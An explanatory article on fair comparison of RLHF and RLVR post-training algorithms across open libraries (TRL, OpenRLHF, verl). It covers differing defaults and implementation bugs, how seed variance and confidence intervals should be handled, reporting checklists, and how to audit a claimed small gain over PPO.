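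### The main open libraries in late 2026

The best-known libraries are Hugging Face's TRL, the open-source project OpenRLHF, and verl, which began at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. *TRL v1.0*, Hugging Face's release announcement from March 2026, compares what they offer.

| Library | Preference methods | Reinforcement learning methods |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others |
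| OpenRLHF | DPO and close variants | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ |
| verl | None | PPO, GRPO, DAPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and others |

Comparing DPO with verl's PPO therefore requires other code. TRL has both, but as separate programs. Hugging Face duplicates code on purpose, because methods change too quickly for a common structure to last. It keeps the copies similar where it can, and large parts of its RLOO and GRPO programs match almost line for line, but a fix to one program still has to go into the others. OpenRLHF instead runs all its reinforcement learning methods through one shared loss layer, and verl manages all of its own from a single trainer process.

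TRL also divides its methods into a stable group, with promises about compatibility, and an experimental group without them. The announcement lists DPO, RLOO and GRPO as stable, but not PPO. A comparison of TRL's GRPO with its PPO may therefore use less dependable code for the PPO baseline.

The libraries differ more in the results they publish. TRL and OpenRLHF mostly offer example scripts, while verl has a table of scores with links to scripts and logs. Ai2, the research institute that trained the Tülu models, publishes scripts and tracked runs for its own models in a fourth library, open-instruct.

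One of those runs shows that a shared library doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Ai2 retrained its OLMo 2 7B chat model with GRPO and got better results than with the original PPO version. Ai2 attributes most of the improvement to the switch from PPO, but adds that the PPO run may have done worse because it left something out. GRPO's advantage may therefore partly reflect a weak PPO run, even though the same team trained both models with the same library.

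### What can a reader learn from verl's table?

verl's *Algorithm Baselines* lists scores on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, for several models and methods. The smallest model is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The table below shows how much each method improved it, measured against two different scores for the untrained model. PRIME is a method that also rewards intermediate steps.

| Training | Score | Gain over 36.4 (older baseline) | Gain over 49.6 (current baseline) |
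|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 56.7 | 20.3 | 7.1 |
| PRIME | 58.7 | 22.3 | 9.1 |
| GRPO with LoRA | 54.3 | 17.9 | 4.7 |

An older version of verl's page listed a score of 36.4 for the untrained model. The current page lists 49.6, which cuts PPO's apparent gain by about two thirds, although the PPO run itself did not change. nano-verl's *Algorithm Baselines*, a copy of the page in an offshoot of the project, still lists 36.4, and both pages list June 18, 2025 as the date of their last update. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reported only 19.6% for a Qwen 2.5 chat model of the same size.

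The table can't show whether PPO is better than GRPO. PPO is 2.4 points ahead, but the log file names show that it used a batch size of 256 and responses of up to 512 tokens, while GRPO used 64 and 1,024. GRPO also trained only LoRA's added matrices. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, before counting variation between training runs. In two other rows with the same model and type of hardware, GRPO leads PPO by 71.4 to 70.5, a gap well below one standard error.

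Readers can learn from the table that a certain score is reachable. If a paper trains the same model with PPO in verl and gets 50 on the same test, its baseline probably falls short by about 7 points or more. Readers can also use the table to check the software. GRPO scored 89.0, 89.8 and 89.6 on Qwen2-7B-Instruct with different systems for spreading the work across processors, so the choice of system seems to matter little for this easy task.

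Each row gives one score, with no spread between seeds and no count of the settings tried. Some rows link to both a command and a log, but others link only to a script. The highest score is 97, for a critic-free method called ReMax on a 7-billion-parameter model, but the script listed with it is named for a 3-billion-parameter model. According to verl, the scoring program accepted answers in only one format for some rows, so better answer extraction might raise those scores.

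### Testing the add-ons in one framework

Sharing a library works best when two methods differ in only a few settings. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* explains how to switch from GRPO to Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes two of GRPO's scaling steps. The user changes how the program averages the loss, turns off the KL term and stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Everything else stays the same, including the data, sampling, reward program and evaluation. If the reward program misses some correct answers, it misses them for both methods, and much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The error doesn't always cancel completely, because a low limit on response length, for example, does more harm to whichever method trains the model to write longer answers.

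*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) used a shared framework to sort out conflicting advice about critic-free methods. GRPO scales rewards within each group of responses, while REINFORCE++ scales them across the batch. GRPO first averages the loss within each response, while DAPO averages it over all tokens. Each method's paper had used its own models, data and code, so the results couldn't settle which choices were better.

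Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments in ROLL, Alibaba's training framework. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a finished chat version. They trained on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 mathematics problems and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. Each batch had 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt, and the learning rate was 0.000001. They started with PPO's clipped loss without a critic and added one technique at a time.

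| Technique | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the loss over all tokens at once | Helped | Usually worse than averaging within each response first |
| Raising the upper clipping limit | Little effect or harmful | Helped |

The best upper clipping limit also depended on model size. The 8-billion-parameter chat model did best at 0.28, DAPO's value, while the 4-billion-parameter one did best at 0.32, the highest value tried, so its optimum may be higher. Ignoring responses that ran over the length limit helped when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, but helped much less at 20,000.

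For base models, the best way to scale rewards was to subtract the mean for each prompt's group of responses and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose one of a prompt's eight responses is correct, while half of the whole batch is correct. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the correct response an advantage of 2.65, while dividing by the batch's gives it 1.75. If four of the eight responses are correct, each correct response gets an advantage of 1 either way. In this example, batch scaling therefore limits the influence of a rare success on the update.

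Liu and colleagues combined this scaling with averaging over all tokens and called the result Lite PPO, although it has no critic. It beat GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO on both base models. With the smaller model, GRPO and DAPO collapsed soon after peaking, while Lite PPO kept improving. The researchers show these results as learning curves, with no table of final scores, so the size of the lead is hard to state.

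This is good evidence that much of what DAPO adds is unnecessary for these base models, but weaker evidence that Lite PPO is the better algorithm in general. Liu and colleagues chose Lite PPO's two techniques because they had worked best in earlier experiments with the same models, data and benchmarks. DAPO, in contrast, included a raised clipping limit that they had just found unhelpful for base models. The published configuration lists one seed. The researchers also credit batch scaling with preventing excessively large updates, and a lower learning rate might have given GRPO some of the same stability.

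The Lite PPO study does not claim that the method suits chat models, and its own results favour other choices for them. Training of any kind improved those models by only about two points. Jian Hu of OpenRLHF, the first author of REINFORCE++, co-wrote the study, which supports the batch-level scaling that REINFORCE++ recommends.

### Defaults and names

A library's defaults can favour the method they were written for, as when Brown and colleagues ran KLQ with TRL's PPO settings. They can also change the method itself. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* explains that by default TRL, unlike the original GRPO, leaves out the KL penalty and doesn't divide each response's loss by the response's length.

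The second change can matter a lot. If a correct response has 100 tokens and a wrong one has 900, the original GRPO gives each response half of the total weight. Averaging over all tokens at once gives the correct response 10% and the wrong one 90%. Both versions appear in papers under the name GRPO.

OpenRLHF also averages over all tokens by default, so a user who selects GRPO and changes nothing else doesn't get the averaging used in the original GRPO. Its RLOO implementation includes PPO's clipping, which Ahmadian and colleagues found unnecessary when they argued for RLOO.

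*Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard for recording agent experiments, counts five incompatible GRPO variants in a single TRL configuration file. It concludes that papers can't be compared if they say only that they used GRPO. As evidence that the choice of variant matters, it cites Dr. GRPO's leads of 7.3 and 15.7 points over two other models on AIME 2024. But other teams trained those models with their own set-ups, so the leads don't measure the effect of loss averaging alone.

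### One bug, many users

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes an error in TRL's GRPO program. When users chose to compute probability ratios for whole responses instead of single tokens, the program corrected the KL penalty with the response's average ratio when it should have used each token's own. The training loss still fell, rewards rose and benchmark scores looked plausible. A contributor eventually found the mistake by reading the code.

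*Evaluation Blindness* probably overcounts the corrupted runs by including every earlier run with this option. TRL turns the KL penalty off by default, and without a penalty there is nothing to miscalculate. The option is best known for its use in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one ratio per response, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets the penalty to zero for GSPO. Only runs with both the option and the penalty switched on were at risk. If such a run was compared with ordinary GRPO, the bug would have harmed only the run with the option, even though both methods ran in the same library.

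Other errors affect several methods at once. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that attempts to reproduce published results uncovered mistakes in how several libraries combined losses across processors and handled the token that ends a response. It attributes differences in scores between papers with seemingly identical data and settings partly to such errors. New libraries can have shared errors too, as the seed bug in OXRL's shared code showed.

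Results can also depend on the software that an implementation uses. *Rollout Cards* cites a report from OpenRLHF users whose reward curves diverged between two versions of vLLM, the program that generated the responses, even with the same seed.

### The same algorithm in two libraries

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, measured how much the choice of library can affect results by running the same methods in verl and in Oat, a smaller research library. The task was 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a good algorithm should eventually learn to solve nearly all of them. "Correction" here means reweighting tokens to allow for small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

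| Method | Peak training accuracy in verl | Peak training accuracy in Oat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (Dr. GRPO variant) | 73% | 84% |
| The same with a token-level correction | 82% | 88% |

The correction raised GRPO's score by 9 points in verl and 4 in Oat, but switching plain GRPO from verl to Oat raised it by 11. Someone who compared plain GRPO in Oat (84%) with the corrected version in verl (82%) would have concluded that the correction made things worse.

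Qi and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from the two libraries' different systems for distributing training. They had already found and fixed a bug in verl's version of Dr. GRPO, so a user of the unmodified code might have got yet another result. All four runs collapsed after their peak, and such peaks may vary a good deal between seeds.

These runs used BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. When Qi and colleagues switched both training and generation to FP16, another 16-bit format, the differences between algorithms became "almost indistinguishable". FP16 rounds numbers more finely, so the probabilities computed by the training and generation software are closer together. A basic policy-gradient method with FP16 reached 99% training accuracy, while the best correction with BF16 reached 95%.

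The methods nearly tied partly because they all solved almost every problem in the test, which left little room for their scores to differ. Scores on AIME, where there was plenty of room, were also close, but AIME has too few problems to reveal modest differences. FP16 also improved training for larger models, including one with 30 billion parameters. So the apparent ranking of algorithms partly reflected how well each one tolerated rounding errors.

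TRL now applies a correction of this kind by default whenever vLLM generates the responses. So what many TRL users run as GRPO includes a method that Qi and colleagues tested against GRPO.

### Who maintains the reference version?

The people who maintain a method's code often didn't invent the method, so they have to work out the intended settings from papers and online discussions. For example, TRL's suggested clip range for GSPO comes from the paper, and its suggestion to omit the KL penalty comes from a comment posted on verl's repository.

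Maintainers also have their own priorities. Hugging Face promotes a method to its stable group when enough people use it to justify maintaining it. That makes sense for a library, but it can leave out an old baseline with few users. OpenRLHF's developers proposed REINFORCE++, and their instructions label one version of it "best for RLVR". They are probably better at running it than at running the competing methods.

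Even a good reference run goes out of date. In January 2026, verl moved its recipes to a separate repository, but several links in the copied baseline table still point to the old folder. It has since begun retiring older parts of its training code in version 0.8.0. OpenRLHF renamed its options, so commands from older papers may no longer run.

A changed default is harder to notice than a command that fails, because the old command still runs but trains the model differently. In May 2025, for example, verl set its default entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its output varied, to zero. TRL's changes also spread to Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular tools built on it.

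A link to an exact version of the code avoids much of this. One GRPO row in verl's table has such a link. Most of the other script links lead to the current version, which may not be the one that produced the score.

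## What should a comparison report?

A link to the exact code shows how a baseline ran, but not how many other settings the researchers tried first or how much the score would change with another seed. Several groups have published lists of what a paper should disclose, and together these lists cover most of what a reader needs to judge whether the algorithms received equal effort.

### The existing lists

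McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* and the *Reproducibility Checklist* from the computational linguistics conference NAACL apply to machine learning papers in general. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds items about fairness between methods. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, by Hochlehnert and colleagues, proposes a protocol for testing reasoning models.

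| What to report | Who asks for it |
|---|---|
| The range searched for each hyperparameter | McGill University, NAACL, Bista |
| The number of runs or tuning trials | McGill University, NAACL, Bista |
| How the researchers chose the final setting | McGill University, NAACL, Bista |
| The average and spread of the results | McGill University, NAACL, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Running time or energy cost | McGill University, NAACL |
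| How the researchers tuned each baseline | Bista |
| Code, with raw logs or model outputs | Bista, Hochlehnert and colleagues |

Reporting the tuning items takes little space. Bista gives a two-sentence sample statement: every algorithm had 30 validation runs on three scenarios, and the final results use fixed settings on five held-out seeds. Bista also recommends reporting whether the final test reuses any validation runs.

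The number of runs should include those used to search for a configuration and those that failed, because leaving out failed runs hides how hard a method is to get working. The default search in *IncentRL* (2026) covers 51 configurations with three seeds each and 2 million steps per run, or 306 million steps in total. Comparing the best configuration with a single fixed run of 2 million steps would ignore more than 99% of the training used to find it.

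Readers also need to know whether the researchers trained each baseline themselves, tested someone else's released model or copied a score from another paper. Copying takes little work but repeats any mistake behind the score, as happened when several papers took their SFT set-up from the LUFFY paper.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ask researchers to run at least ten seeds on small tests such as AIME, and to tune the temperature and top-p for each model and then keep them fixed across tasks. The papers they examined used from 1 to 64 attempts at each AIME question and length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. But the ten seeds are repeated tests of the same trained model, so a paper can follow the full protocol with a single training run per method.

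Proposals for RLHF and RLVR go further on budgets. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* calls for curves that compare methods at matched budgets and show the variance, plus a check for contaminated tests. For DPO experiments, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) requires every method to use the same number of preference pairs, training steps, generated tokens and judge queries, unless the paper reports a separate cost-adjusted comparison. *RHyVE* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, uses "locked" comparisons, in which the researchers fix the methods, seeds and metrics before combining any results so that they can't later drop a seed with unfavorable results.

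### Do papers comply?

The general evidence on reporting isn't encouraging. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) says that Gundersen and Kjensmo surveyed 400 papers from two AI conferences and found that none documented every variable needed to reproduce the results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that when the machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced a checklist in 2019, error bars were marked as not applicable for 36% of submissions. Some of those submissions were presumably pure theory, but theory papers probably didn't make up a third of all submissions.

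NeurIPS now rejects papers that leave out the checklist, but its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) tell reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not a reason for rejection. The 2025 version, reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), lets authors answer "no" if, for example, they left out error bars because calculating them would take too much compute. *DyJR* (2026), an RLVR paper, answers "no" when asked whether it discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, although it says it supplies the main training configuration.

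This leniency has a purpose, since a stricter rule would tempt authors to answer "yes" even when it was untrue. But nobody checks the answers against the experiments. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* describes this as verifying "intention, not execution". In 2024 NeurIPS tested a language model that compared authors' answers with the text of their papers. In one review printed in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), the model treated the authors' list of figures with error bars as evidence of compliance. It could not check whether the bars came from repeated runs.

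Three of the best-known RLHF comparisons omit details that would help reveal unequal effort. Rafailov and colleagues and Ahmadian and colleagues leave out PPO settings, and the SimPO paper leaves out the best settings for competing methods. Three papers can't establish how common such omissions are, but each omission makes it harder to tell how well the researchers ran a baseline.

### What three seeds can show

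The "± 1.0" in a score of 47.9 ± 1.0 can describe the spread between training runs, the spread between repeated tests of one model, or the uncertainty from a limited number of questions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about small-budget RLVR, points out that researchers can work out how many seeds they need only from the spread between training runs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* likewise treats training seeds as the units of the experiment, and test prompts as repeated measurements of one trained model.

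This score is a real one. In *MLToolBench* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 with three training seeds, and 1.0 is the standard deviation $s$. A 95% confidence interval for the average is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If someone repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true average. $t$ is close to 1.96 with many seeds but 4.30 with three, because three scores give a poor estimate of the spread. The interval is therefore ±2.5 points, from 45.4 to 50.4, much wider than a reader would assume from "± 1.0". *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) uses this wider kind of interval for its three-seed results.

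Now take an invented paper that claims method X beats PPO by 1.5 points, with a similar spread between seeds.

| Seed | PPO | Method X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0 | 48.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 48.1 | 49.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 48.9 | 50.6 | 1.7 |
| Average | 48.0 | 49.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

If the six runs are independent, the 95% interval for X's lead is −0.7 to 3.7 points, so X could be slightly worse than PPO or much better. If each PPO run is paired with an X run by seed, the analysis can use the three differences instead. The same six scores then give an interval of 0.8 to 2.2 points, which supports the claim.

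Pairing is valid only if a shared seed affects both runs in the same way, for example by giving them the same data order. If the seed only controls how each model samples its responses, the first PPO run is unrelated to the first X run, and the consistent differences in the table are due to chance. If X's scores had been in the order 50.6, 48.6, 49.3, the paired interval would run from −3.0 to 6.0. Researchers should therefore decide whether to pair the runs before they see the scores. Readers can't calculate any of these intervals from the two averages alone.

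Many papers use the bootstrap instead. A program draws scores at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the averages. With three seeds, the program draws the lowest score all three times in 1 of 27 cases (3.7%). That is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. For PPO that is 47.0 to 48.9, less than half as wide as the proper interval of 45.6 to 50.4. If scores are equally likely to land above or below the true average, all three land on the same side, and the interval misses the true average, about 25% of the time rather than the intended 5%.

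Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that bootstrap intervals from three runs on a suite of 26 Atari games were also too narrow. They trained five algorithms 100 times each and found that published scores, based on 5 to 20 runs, could be far from the typical result. For suites of many tasks, they recommend the interquartile mean, which limits the effect of extreme scores by averaging only the middle half. This helps little with three scores on one benchmark, which are too few to have a meaningful middle half. They also prefer intervals to significance tests, because readers tend to take "not significant" to mean "no difference". Readers are less likely to make that mistake when they see an interval such as −0.7 to 3.7.

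### How many seeds are enough?

Verma gives a standard formula for the number of seeds per method:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs. With this many seeds, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Verma's own runs varied by about 5 points, so a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. (A caption in the book calls a 5-point gain defensible after three seeds, which contradicts both the formula and the table it describes.)

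With the 1-point spread in *MLToolBench*, detecting a 1.5-point difference takes about seven seeds per method, or slightly more after allowing for the small sample. With the 0.2-point spread that Limozin and colleagues measured across six benchmarks, three seeds would be plenty. Because the number of seeds needed depends on the spread, a paper needs to report the spread too. Three runs give only an uncertain estimate of it, since a measured standard deviation of 1.0 is compatible with a true one from about 0.5 to 6.3.

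*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simple navigation task from classic reinforcement learning on which several kinds of confidence interval computed from 10 runs missed the true average. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, but few RLHF teams could do that many runs at full size.

### Comparing answers question by question

Researchers can get more out of a test by comparing two models on each question. Suppose one X model and one PPO model answer the same 1,000 questions. X gets 495 right and PPO gets 480. X alone solves 75 questions, PPO alone solves 60, and they agree on the rest. The standard error of the difference, in questions, is

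$$\sqrt{75 + 60 - \frac{(75-60)^2}{1000}} \approx 11.6$$

This gives a lead of 1.5 ± 2.3 points. Treating the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions would give ±4.4. The paired comparison is nearly twice as precise and needs no extra questions, though here it still can't rule out a tie. The researchers would need about 2,300 questions to reduce the margin of error to ±1.5 points at the same rate of disagreement.

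*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap, which draws the same random selection of questions for every method. Its 95% margin for a single MATH-500 score is 2.5 to 3.8 points. Very small tests have much larger margins of error. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a 500-question sample. Even a very large test doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

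Testing on several benchmarks raises the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many variants of DPO did. With six independent benchmarks, the risk reaches 26%. Bista suggests the same corrections that Li used. For six benchmarks, a Bonferroni correction would widen the unpaired interval for X's lead from ±2.2 to ±3.9 points. A lead on all six is still weaker evidence than leads in six separate experiments, because all the scores come from the same three training runs.

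### Auditing a lead of 1.5 points

Suppose the invented paper describes its experiment in six lines and gives none of the details discussed above.

| Line in the paper | What is missing | An answer that leaves the claim undecided | A finding that overturns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X scored 49.5 and PPO 48.0, averaged over three seeds" | The six scores and whether the seeds were paired | Independent runs, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.7 | PPO is clearly ahead after 20 more seeds |
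| "We tuned X's learning rate and KL penalty" | PPO's search | X had 20 tries and PPO had one | PPO reaches 50.5 after the same search |
| "PPO used the library's default settings" | λ, batch size and the library's version | λ was 0.95 and responses ran to thousands of tokens | PPO reaches 51 with λ = 1 |
| "Both methods started from the same SFT model" | That model's score | It scored 49.0, so PPO made it worse | A repaired PPO run beats X |
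| "We report the best checkpoint" | The data used to choose it, and whether PPO had the same choice | The researchers chose on the test questions for both methods | At the last checkpoint, PPO is ahead |
| "We count a question as solved if the boxed answer is correct" | The models' full outputs | PPO often leaves out the box | PPO leads after a fair re-marking |

Missing information can leave the claim undecided, but only a result can overturn it, and getting one usually means training PPO again. Saved checkpoints and outputs are valuable because they make the last two checks possible without any training.

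The search is the biggest worry here. In the earlier example, where configurations had a 2-point spread, giving one of two identical methods 20 tries and the other one try produced a 3.7-point lead. X's lead is less than half of that. If PPO had 20 tries and X had one, leaving out the number of tries would have hidden the best argument for X.

With the starting model's score, readers can also measure PPO's shortfall. If the SFT model scored 49.0, at least 1.0 of the 1.5 points would come from a bad PPO run, and X would have improved on the starting model by only 0.5 points.

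The claim also omits how much compute each method used, which would change what the claim means. If X sampled four times as many responses as PPO, its lead could be real and still be weak evidence that its update rule is better.

### Warning signs for readers

Readers can check a few things in minutes without rerunning anything.

- A baseline scores below its published result for the same model and test, such as a score in verl's table. A different prompt or answer rule could also explain the gap, but it would still need explaining.
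- The best setting lies at the edge of the search range, as most of the best learning rates in Spangher and colleagues' study did. This matters most when it happens to the baseline. It is harmless if the scores have already levelled off by the edge.
- A rival falls below its starting model, as iterative DPO did on introductory programming problems in Xu and colleagues' study. The rival may be a bad method for the task, but more often the run has a poor setting or a bug. A drop on a skill that the training didn't target is less suspicious, since preference training can really damage mathematics.
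- Different seeds give identical scores. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, this revealed that the seeds weren't reaching the training code.

Released code lets readers find problems that a table of scores would not reveal, though checking it takes longer. *IncentRL* describes two such problems in its own search script. The baseline was supposed to have a penalty of zero, but the script raised it to 0.00001. The script could also load a result from an earlier round and credit it to a later one. Neither problem necessarily affected the results.

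### The objection of cost

Many researchers would reply that they can't repeat large runs. *HyperEyes* (2026), which trains search agents with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, reports its main results from one seed and repeats only the smaller model's reinforcement learning stage with three seeds. That is a reasonable compromise, but noise at one model size may not predict noise at another. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters stayed within 1.4 points of each other, while two runs at 3 billion differed by 4.1 points (16.5% and 12.4%).

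The objection applies only to extra runs. Listing the search range, the number of tries, each seed's score and the source of each baseline takes almost no extra work, because the researchers already have this information. They can also compute intervals and paired comparisons from existing results.

A team can limit the cost of the extra runs by searching on a small model and then checking the result at full size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports that its roughly 240 runs, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, cost about $705. But the small experiments have to resemble the full-size one. Five methods that Li trained on grade-school problems at 1.5 billion parameters differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on the harder MATH benchmark, so a sweep scored on MATH would have shown almost no difference between them. The best settings may also change with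 model size, and by different amounts for each method, so the full-size check should include at least a few learning rates for the baseline.

A fixed number of runs also has to be divided between searching over settings and repeating a configuration with different seeds. Omi and colleagues found that the choice of settings caused most of the variation in scores across a whole search, while the scores of the best configurations differed much less. They searched widely first, then trained a configuration at the 95th percentile with five seeds. This relies less on a lucky run than choosing the top configuration would. The same order makes sense for RLHF, because running a badly tuned PPO with five seeds only gives a more precise estimate of its bad score.

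Researchers can also reduce the noise. Verma found that training with 4-bit numbers cut the standard deviation between seeds to about a third, which reduced the number of seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about seven. But this compares the methods under 4-bit training, which may favour one of them.

Researchers can also save compute by using published runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues overturned several claimed gains by retesting released models, without training any. Such work has had few rewards, but that may be changing. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), reproducibility papers that pass review at the journal TMLR and are then accepted will have their own track at the December 2026 conference in Sydney.

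A team that can run each method only once can still publish a useful result if it narrows its claim. "Our X run scored 1.5 points higher than a PPO run with default settings" may help someone choose a training recipe, but it doesn't support the claim that X is the better algorithm.
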